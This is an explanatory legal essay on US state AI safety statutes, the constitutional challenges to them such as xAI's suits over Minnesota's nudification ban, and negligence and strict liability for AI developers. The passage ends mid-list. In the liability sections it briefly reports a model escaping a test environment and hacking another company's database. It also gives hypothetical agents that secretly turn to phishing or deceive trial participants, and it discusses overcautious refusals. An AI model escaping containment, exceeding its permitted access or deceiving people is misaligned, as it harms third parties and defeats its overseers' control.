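# Constitutional limits and reasonableness standards for AI safety laws

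## The laws in question and how courts review them

AI safety laws are statutes that aim to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, usually by placing duties on the companies that build or offer them. In the United States, most of them come from state legislatures because Congress has passed no general AI safety law. Many bills require developers to take reasonable care or forbid them to release a model that carries an unreasonable risk. Reasonable care is the care that a sensible firm would take in the same circumstances. A risk is unreasonable if its expected harm is too great to justify, given the burden of reducing it and the benefit of the activity. Courts also apply a kind of reasonableness test to the statute itself, asking whether the legislature had a good enough aim and whether the law fits that aim closely enough.

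Whether a law is constitutional is a separate question from whether a developer complies with it. A careful developer can persuade a court to strike down a law it could easily have obeyed.

### The state laws

California set the pattern for AI safety laws. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would also have required a full shutdown capability, safety protocols before training and yearly outside audits, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

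A year later he signed SB 53, which leaves all of that out and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, an account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that the state does not tell companies which standards or methods to adopt, but a company that has written a framework has to follow it. (Singer was a lead writer of the policy report on which the law draws.)

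New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way, but only after the legislature had passed it. The 2025 text prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law. The amendments adopt California's revenue threshold and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

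Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either by requiring a yearly independent audit. While the bill awaited Governor J.B. Pritzker's signature, the law firm Akerman reported that he was eager to sign it. Colorado's SB 24-205 instead targeted discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in *xAI v. Weiser*, the United States joined the suit on xAI's side, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect.

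| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of the largest models | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, outside audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California AB 2013 (2024) | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Publish a summary of the training data | In force since January 1, 2026; xAI attacks it in *xAI v. Bonta* |
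| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, with most duties on the large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and on safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Frontier developers, with most duties on the large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
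| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large frontier developers | Much as in SB 53, plus yearly independent audits | Passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5; core duties date from January 1, 2028 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Colorado repealed it in 2026; a scaled-down replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect January 1, 2027 |

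The shift from duties of care to duties of disclosure changes which constitutional objections matter. Companies can challenge a requirement to act reasonably as too vague, and a requirement to publish information as compelled speech.

### Powers, rights and the standard of review

State legislatures can regulate AI under the police power, their general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare, so they do not need a clause in the federal Constitution authorizing them to do so. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the most important of these for AI is the power to regulate interstate commerce.

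Some constitutional limits on the states protect the federal structure. Valid federal law displaces state law (preemption), and courts read Congress's commerce power as also limiting state laws that burden trade across state lines (the dormant commerce clause). Other limits protect the rights of people and companies, including freedom of speech, due process, compensation for property the government takes, and freedom from unreasonable searches. The Bill of Rights at first bound only the federal government, but courts now apply most of it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment.

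The standard of review is how strong a justification a court requires from the government for a law. The structural limits have their own tests, but the standards for claims about rights can be roughly ranked from least to most demanding.

Rational basis review is the most lenient standard, and it applies to laws that affect no specially protected right or group. Such a law stands if it is rationally related to a legitimate aim. The challenger bears the burden of ruling out every reason that could support the law, including those no legislator voiced, while the government need not produce any evidence. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court accepted that the rule might be wasteful in many cases, but it was enough that the legislature could have thought prescriptions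 useful. Courts had once been far more demanding. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905) the Supreme Court struck down a cap on bakers' working hours because it found the cap unreasonable, but it abandoned that approach to economic laws in the late 1930s. A developer defending a negligence suit needs a better justification than the merely conceivable one that is now enough to save a statute.

Under the two stricter standards, the burden shifts to the government to justify the law. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important or substantial aim and a reasonably close fit between aim and means. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling aim and narrow tailoring, and courts seldom uphold laws under it. The outcome of most speech cases depends on which of the two applies. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws.

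A 2026 Minnesota statute shows how much depends on the level of scrutiny a court applies. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture, which means altering or generating a realistic image showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. Penalties run up to $500,000. Liability is strict, according to xAI's complaint as reported in Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026), so a platform can be liable even if it did not know what the user was doing. The ban makes no exception for consent, and Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that it could even reach people who edit photographs of themselves.

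The law would pass rational basis review, since preventing sexual humiliation is a legitimate aim and a ban on the tools plainly serves it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show that it could protect people less effectively without the law and that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law meets this test, because anyone with an internet connection can make such an image in seconds and the state need not choose the least restrictive means at this level. The law would probably fail strict scrutiny, because a narrower law with an exception for consent was available. Masnick notes that Minnesota's own Supreme Court had already explained how a law on intimate images could pass strict scrutiny, in a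 2020 case about people who share real ones.

The parties first dispute which level of scrutiny applies. xAI argues that the ban restricts speech based on its content. Minnesota replies that the ban regulates a feature of a tool. It cites a federal appeals court's comparison to selling lock picks, which is no more expressive because a buyer might use them to read a locked-up book. *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) is a problem for the state because the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to an ordinance that classified signs by their message, regardless of the town's motives. Whether a picture counts as nudified also depends on what it shows. No court has yet chosen between the two readings.

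### How a challenge proceeds

To challenge one of these laws in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires an injury that the law causes and that a ruling could remedy. A company can sue before it is fined if the threat of enforcement is credible, but the law must cover it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have trouble challenging SB 53's framework duty, which does not apply to it.

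*Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's earlier ban on election deepfakes, shows how exacting courts can be about who may sue. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the February 2026 ruling by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. Christopher Kohls made an AI-generated video of Kamala Harris and labelled it as parody. The statute covers only videos that a reasonable person would take for real, so his labelled video fell outside the ban and he lacked standing. He argued that the law would deter others from sharing his videos, but the record showed more than 240,000 shares and no evidence that anyone had held back. His co-plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had standing because she had shared the video without a label.

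Companies that offer AI tools face a further problem, since the speech at stake may belong to their users. Courts let one party assert another's rights only in limited circumstances, though they are somewhat more lenient when the party claims that a law restricts far too much speech. xAI's terms forbid users to nudify real people, and the company has sued users for doing so. Minnesota argues that xAI's interests therefore conflict with its users' interests, and that the company fails even the more lenient test.

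A challenger also chooses how much of the law to attack. An as-applied challenge concerns one use of the law, and a win leaves the law in force for other uses. A facial challenge concerns all or most of its uses. The facial challenger usually has to show that there are no circumstances in which the law would be valid. In free-speech cases, the challenger only has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

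*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) required courts to carry out that comparison in full. Trade groups had challenged Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate content, and the lower courts had focused almost entirely on the news feeds of the largest platforms. The Supreme Court sent both cases back. A court must first work out which activities, by which actors, the law covers. It must then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest. This is laborious for an AI statute. A company that wanted to strike down all of SB 53 on free-speech grounds would have to address the frameworks, model reports, incident reports and whistleblower rules, and could not rest its case on the most objectionable one. In its own case, Minnesota points to plainly lawful applications, such as blocking tools from producing child sexual abuse material, and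 says that xAI has effectively conceded them.

If a court finds one provision invalid, it still has to decide whether the others survive. For a state statute, this question, called severability, is governed by state law. California courts, for example, ask whether the invalid part can be separated grammatically and functionally from the rest, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest without it. A court could strike down Illinois's audit duty on its own and leave the state's disclosure duties in force.

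Litigation can take years, so challengers usually begin by asking for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the case proceeds. Judges weigh four factors: how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to others, and the public interest. The last two merge when the government is the defendant. Harm is irreparable, roughly, when money paid later could not make up for it. The Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms qualifies, and many courts treat a strong speech claim as close to sufficient for an injunction, though the Eighth Circuit does not. According to Minnesota's brief, the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction in *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026) because the trial judge had presumed the other factors from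 the speech claim instead of examining irreparable harm separately.

Most court rulings on AI laws so far are of this early kind, which predict the outcome from limited evidence. Some do not reach the constitutional question. In *Kohls*, the plaintiffs paused their case for a year while they appealed the denial of an injunction, and they told the Eighth Circuit that they wanted guidance on the merits. The court declined to give any and upheld the denial solely because Franson had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for.

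### xAI v. Ellison

xAI's first three attempts to stop the nudification ban failed for the same reason. The governor signed the law on May 7, 2026, and it was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for emergency relief two days later. On July 31 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused a temporary restraining order because a company that waits nearly three months does not seem to face immediate harm.

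Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, again chiefly because of delay and lack of irreparable harm. The state had contrasted xAI's timing with that of the challengers to Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day. They sued between May 19 and June 3, early enough for full argument and a ruling in July. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frank also found xAI had not shown that its feared losses were likely to come soon. By then the company had disabled the capability for Minnesota users of Grok, its chatbot and image generator, and was moderating over 10% more of their image-editing prompts. A plaintiff bringing a speech claim might respond that this extra blocking is itself the injury.

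On the other side, Frank weighed the state's interest in curbing the images, which xAI did not dispute, and found that the balance tipped "steeply" towards Minnesota. He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. His opinion did not discuss xAI's likelihood of success, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

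The argument that the plaintiff waited too long to sue is weaker against xAI than it was in *Kohls*. Franson had lived under the deepfake law for more than a year before she sued. xAI sued before the nudification ban took effect, and Masnick notes that suits filed just before a law takes effect are not unusual. He also finds it odd to doubt the urgency when each use of the tool could cost $500,000.

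The Eighth Circuit may have had similar doubts. On October 2 it granted xAI an injunction that puts the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, gave no reasons. Judges weigh much the same four factors for this kind of injunction, so the panel presumably found some merit in xAI's case, perhaps on the speech claim, the size of the penalties or Frank's treatment of the delay. The appeal was still pending in early November, and Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thought it might settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

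## What a duty of reasonable care asks of an AI developer

AI developers in the United States owed a duty of reasonable care before any legislature wrote an AI bill. The duty comes from negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for injuries they carelessly cause. Most of it is judge-made state law, though California also has it in its Civil Code. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists under existing law the rule that people are responsible for injuries due to their "want of ordinary care or skill".

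A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law awards damages for that kind of injury. Each of these elements raises difficulties when the defendant has built a general-purpose model.

### Duty, misuse and modification

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, Lawfare, 2024). For example, a patient harmed because a cyberattack shut down her hospital could sue a developer she had never dealt with.

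The extent of the duty depends largely on what the developer could foresee. A company that sells a model for reading X-rays can list most of the ways it might fail. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot, Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because it has so many uses. Misuse in general is still foreseeable, since some of a model's millions of users will be criminals. If that were enough for liability, a developer would have to pay damages when its model taught a beginner to code and he used that skill to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Ramakrishnan thinks almost every court would reject that result.

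Judges can rule that no duty of care exists in a whole class of cases. They have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have a driving licence. They are less willing to rule this way when a defendant fails to secure something very dangerous. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from a death in the 2001 anthrax attacks, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Most uses of a frontier model resemble the car case, but a few resemble the anthrax case. If a thief used a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to make a pathogen, a developer that had protected them poorly would have trouble arguing that its case differed from *Stevens*.

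Modification after release raises a similar problem. Suppose a university carelessly retrains a developer's model as a diagnostic tool, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan would hold the university responsible, and the developer only if it had reason to expect carelessness. But if the developer posts the weights online for anyone to download, removing the safeguards takes only modest technical skill, and the developer can neither withdraw the model nor monitor its use. A careful developer would presumably have to judge such a model by what it can do without its safeguards, as an early draft of SB 1047 required.

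Some people in the industry want much less liability for misuse. Ramakrishnan cites the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who argues that liability should arise only from specific applications, not from the underlying models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting developers who opt into private certification from tort liability for their customers' misuse. Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity indefensible, though he does not say where the line should fall. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, call safe harbours from liability a risky bet while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has found robust ways to reduce them.

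### Breach and the Hand formula

A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable care. The best-known way to make this precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

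B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice P stands for the reduction in probability that the precaution would achieve.

Suppose a $20 million test before a model's release would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. That reduction of 0.8 percentage points saves $8 million in expectation, which is less than the test costs, so the developer may skip it. If the harm would be $10 billion, the same test saves $80 million in expectation, and the developer is negligent if it skips it.

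The answer also changes with the estimate of the risk. In every row below, the $20 million test removes four-fifths of the risk.

| Chance of harm without the test | Chance with the test | Expected saving if the harm is $1 billion | Expected saving if the harm is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | $0.8 million (test not due) | $8 million (test not due) |
| 1% | 0.2% | $8 million (test not due) | $80 million (test due) |
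| 5% | 1% | $40 million (test due) | $400 million (test due) |

Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten about the chance that a new model will help someone carry out a kind of attack that has never happened. For the $10 billion harm, the outcome of the case depends on which estimate is used. Carmakers can estimate probabilities from decades of crash data, but developers have no such record for catastrophic misuse. Their tests before release mostly measure what a model can do, not how many people will try to misuse it or how many will succeed. The burden is uncertain too, because it includes whatever users lose while they wait for the model.

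Very large losses create a different problem. For a harm of $200 billion, the test is worth its price if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. Whether almost any precaution seems mandatory or pointless then depends on how seriously someone takes the scenario.

Jurors seldom hear the formula. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful to lawyers planning their arguments and to judges deciding whether a claim should reach a jury.

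### Custom, standards and a firm's own promises

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, much of a trial would concern other evidence of what careful firms do. Competitors' practices are relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard weather warnings in time to take shelter, but tug owners did not generally supply receivers. Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new and available devices.

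A frontier developer therefore cannot defend limited testing just by showing that its rivals test no more than it does. If one developer uses an affordable safeguard, a plaintiff can argue that other developers should have used it too.

Published standards can fill some of the gap. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues note in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that courts look to reasonable practice and not merely common practice, so voluntary standards such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, can carry legal weight. But a standard helps a plaintiff only if it is specific enough for a developer to violate. Choi describes much of NIST's AI framework in *AI Malpractice* (2024) as "underdetermined" and points out that it is not a checklist.

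A developer's safety framework may contain specific commitments. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks, so a plaintiff could show a jury that a company skipped a test it had publicly promised. Courts usually admit a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care but don't treat them as the legal standard. A firm is therefore not automatically negligent if it breaks a promise that goes beyond what the law requires, and it can still be liable if the framework it follows is careless.

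Ramakrishnan warns, however, that tort law gives companies a reason not to investigate their products, because their own records can be used against them. A study of a model's dangers may help show that the company was diligent, but it may also help a plaintiff prove causation. If the study shows that the company knew of a serious risk, it can also expose the company to punitive damages, which punish the defendant and come on top of compensation for the victim. He thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover risks.

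*Raine v. OpenAI* illustrates the kind of evidence involved. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to the complaint, OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google release, and chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on mental health, and that the model passed. A jury can weigh these claims without understanding how the network produces its answers. Ramakrishnan compares this to cases about human error, which courts decide without explaining what happened in the person's brain.

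Plaintiffs will still need experts to explain which tests were available and what they would have shown. These experts may be hard to find, since many independent testers used to work for the frontier companies, may still own shares in them and rely on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan proposes adapting an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a child to kill himself, could reach the jury without further proof of carelessness. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

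### Causation and damage

A plaintiff must also show that the developer's breach caused her injury, not just that the model did. If the developer skipped a test, she must show that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter rules, argues that this will often be too difficult because AI models are so opaque.

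Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, when a manufacturer fails to give a warning, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), where doctors had prescribed a patient an overdose, a federal appeals court held that causation can be inferred when an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident and that kind of accident then happens. This reasoning would help a plaintiff whose injury is exactly the kind a skipped test was meant to prevent, but only if the judge were willing to extend it to AI.

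Causation is harder to prove when a criminal uses the model to cause the harm. The victim of a cyberattack has to show that the attacker used this particular model and could not have managed without it. The developer's logs may supply the proof if the attacker used its own service, but there may be no record if he downloaded the weights. The riskier way of releasing a model can therefore leave less evidence against the developer. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law partly offsets this, because a court may find the choice of a riskier release careless in itself.

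*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) examines whether existing doctrines, including market-share liability, can deal with such harms. California's Supreme Court adopted market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where the plaintiffs could not identify which company had made the drug their mothers took. The court allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. The approach fits AI poorly because AI models differ in their capabilities and safeguards, while the drug was much the same whoever made it.

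The last element of negligence is damage. Negligence law readily covers physical injury and property damage, but purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan argues that a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may therefore have no negligence claim against anyone. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care that AI agents do not do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

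Negligence damages compensate for injury, so people normally can't sue for them until someone is hurt. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe in advance. A statutory duty of care can let a state act earlier.

### Strict liability as the rival

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and someone blasting with dynamite. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and he wants it to cover frontier AI. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, such an activity must create a highly significant risk even when everyone involved is careful, and it must not be in common use. Weil argues that training frontier models clearly meets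 the second condition because it takes enormous computing resources, but he expects the first to be disputed.

Ramakrishnan sees more obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them, and dangerous capabilities will become more common as more developers catch up. A legislature could set both obstacles aside by statute, so the more important disagreement is about which rule would work better.

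Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that courts define reasonable care too narrowly. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects judges likewise to ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. This would be a serious gap, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A firm that need only match established practice has no reason to look for better techniques. It would have one if it had to pay for all the harm it causes.

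Ramakrishnan reads the cases as showing that deciding to release a product can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who said its model's behaviour was impossible to predict, and he found no AI company that had tried this defence. Even if Weil is right about how courts treat driving, which society broadly accepts, they may treat the release of a dangerous model differently. But a court would have to weigh a model's risks against all its benefits, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a drug.

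Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability also centres on those benefits. A developer receives only part of the value its model creates, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it will be too cautious. For example, a developer liable for every overdose would train its model to refuse questions about safe doses of common medicines far too often. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that the government reward the benefits with subsidies instead. Ramakrishnan answers that even a generously subsidised company would gain by refusing the risky question. This reply is strong for everyday information but weaker for capabilities such as designing a pathogen, which few people need and where excessive caution does society less harm.

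Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities of that kind, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid on its own presumably would. The answer is less clear for a model that finds flaws in complex software, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do.

Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill Weil helped design, would make the developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. Weil's example is an agent that is told to start a profitable internet business and secretly turns to phishing and identity theft. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would cover many of the same cases but, unlike SB 358, would allow the developer a defence of reasonable care.

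Products liability, which falls between negligence and strict liability, holds sellers responsible for defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. A Lawfare article argues that AI's capacity to cause harm on a massive scale justifies classifying it as a product. But products liability generally requires a sale or distribution, so it would not cover stolen weights or a model a company uses only internally. Ramakrishnan points to a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Negligence law applies to such a case because it does not depend on a sale.

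### Whether courts can judge model development

In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a negligence claim to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide in this case whether they took reasonable care. Frazier's *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) starts from the ruling and argues that norms for AI are still forming, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to enforce liability consistently. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin had raised a similar worry about self-driving cars, predicting costly disputes over obscure engineering failures.

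Bryan Choi also thinks the lack of settled practices matters, but he does not reject negligence. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) proposes shifting attention from AI systems to the people who design, test and maintain them. Courts have long experience judging whether people did their work carefully. Choi's *AI Malpractice* explores a professional standard of care like the one for doctors. That model depends on a profession with shared practices, which AI development does not yet have. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reports that Choi considers strict liability preferable in the near term.

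Weil draws the same conclusion from the courts' limited expertise. Under strict liability, a judge does not have to decide which precautions were reasonable in a highly technical field. He adds that a jury can learn from a system's failure, whereas a regulator has to set rules in advance. But a jury that sees only the failure may exaggerate how predictable it was. His proposal for catastrophic risks would also require courts to estimate probabilities at least as uncertain as those in the Hand formula.

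### Harms larger than a firm can pay

Any rule that relies on damages is weaker when the harm exceeds what the defendant owns. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in such cases. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. It can spend $10 million on safety to reduce the chance to 1%, $50 million to reach 0.5%, or $200 million to reach 0.1%. Under the Hand formula, even the $200 million option is easily worth it, because going from 0.5% to 0.1% reduces expected harm by $800 million for an extra $150 million.

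The developer, however, cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, spending an extra $40 million to cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would reduce its expected losses by only $25 million, so it chooses the cheapest option, at $10 million. Under negligence, it can avoid liability by taking enough care. If courts required the $50 million option, the developer would choose it, because the $10 million option plus a 1% chance of losing everything would cost it an expected $60 million.

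This advantage is limited, because even with no precautions the developer's own expected loss is only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. A company that cared only about its own money would not spend $200 million to avoid that loss, whichever rule applied. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt all of these measures, but by his own numbers the incentive is too small to justify the most protective one.

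In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He concludes that courts should make developers pay punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

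The Constitution may not allow an award of that size. Weil acknowledges that courts usually require malice or recklessness, and that due process concerns make them reluctant to approve high multiples of the actual damages. His example has a ratio of 200 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. Weil's best precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But that case concerned potential harm to the plaintiff, while most of the people at risk in Weil's example are not parties to the suit. The due process limit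 would still apply even if a statute removed the requirement of malice.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither find an insurer nor set aside enough money could not deploy its model. Developers would therefore pay for risk from the start. But insurers would have the same trouble estimating the probabilities, and few could cover a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars.

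Weil concedes that his approach works poorly if catastrophes are likely to come without near misses. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a company more reckless, because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose and may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. In 2024 he suggested that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law, but in his 2026 article he calls for laws that require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent parties to check that they do.

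## How bills have worded the duty, and whether the words are too vague

Negligence law rarely has to define reasonable care in advance, because a jury decides after an accident what care was required. A statute that applies before any accident has to give companies more guidance. Between March and August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and the committees that amended it tried three wordings of the duty, all using the word "reasonable". In March the word described what a developer could rule out, in June the confidence its safety plan provided, and in August the developer's conduct.

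### SB 1047's three formulas

The March version depended on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform as well, a developer had to consider whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a hazardous capability as one that made certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a margin for safety, allow for changes others might make to the model after training, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury.

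The bill exempted developers that could make this determination from most of its requirements. The rest had to build in a full shutdown capability, write and follow a safety protocol, and hold off training while an unreasonable risk remained. The bill excused a good-faith mistake in the determination if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model, unless the determination had been unreasonable from the start.

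Few frontier developers could have made the determination honestly, because they would have had to rule out any possibility, even a 1% chance, that a model that did not exist yet would have certain abilities.

In June the legislature moved to drop the exemption. Under the amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), every covered developer needed a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence, so the new wording allowed some doubt. The duty still concerned the result, however. The protocol had to name tests sufficient to provide that assurance, and a careful company might find that none existed.

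The August version required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Wiener's office said reasonable care had centuries of common law behind it. The duty now concerned the developer's conduct, so a company could meet it by doing what a careful firm would do, even if doubts remained.

Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend and still estimates a 2% chance that its model could help a beginner build a biological weapon. Under the March wording, the developer could not have excluded the possibility. Under the June wording, it would have had to argue that 98% confidence was high enough. Under the August wording, the question would have been whether a careful firm would have tested more or added safeguards.

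But all three versions also prohibited releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had taken reasonable care in building it. A 2% chance of mass casualties could well be unreasonable under the test used in negligence law, which weighs burden against expected harm.

The August text listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in judging care:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
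- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models
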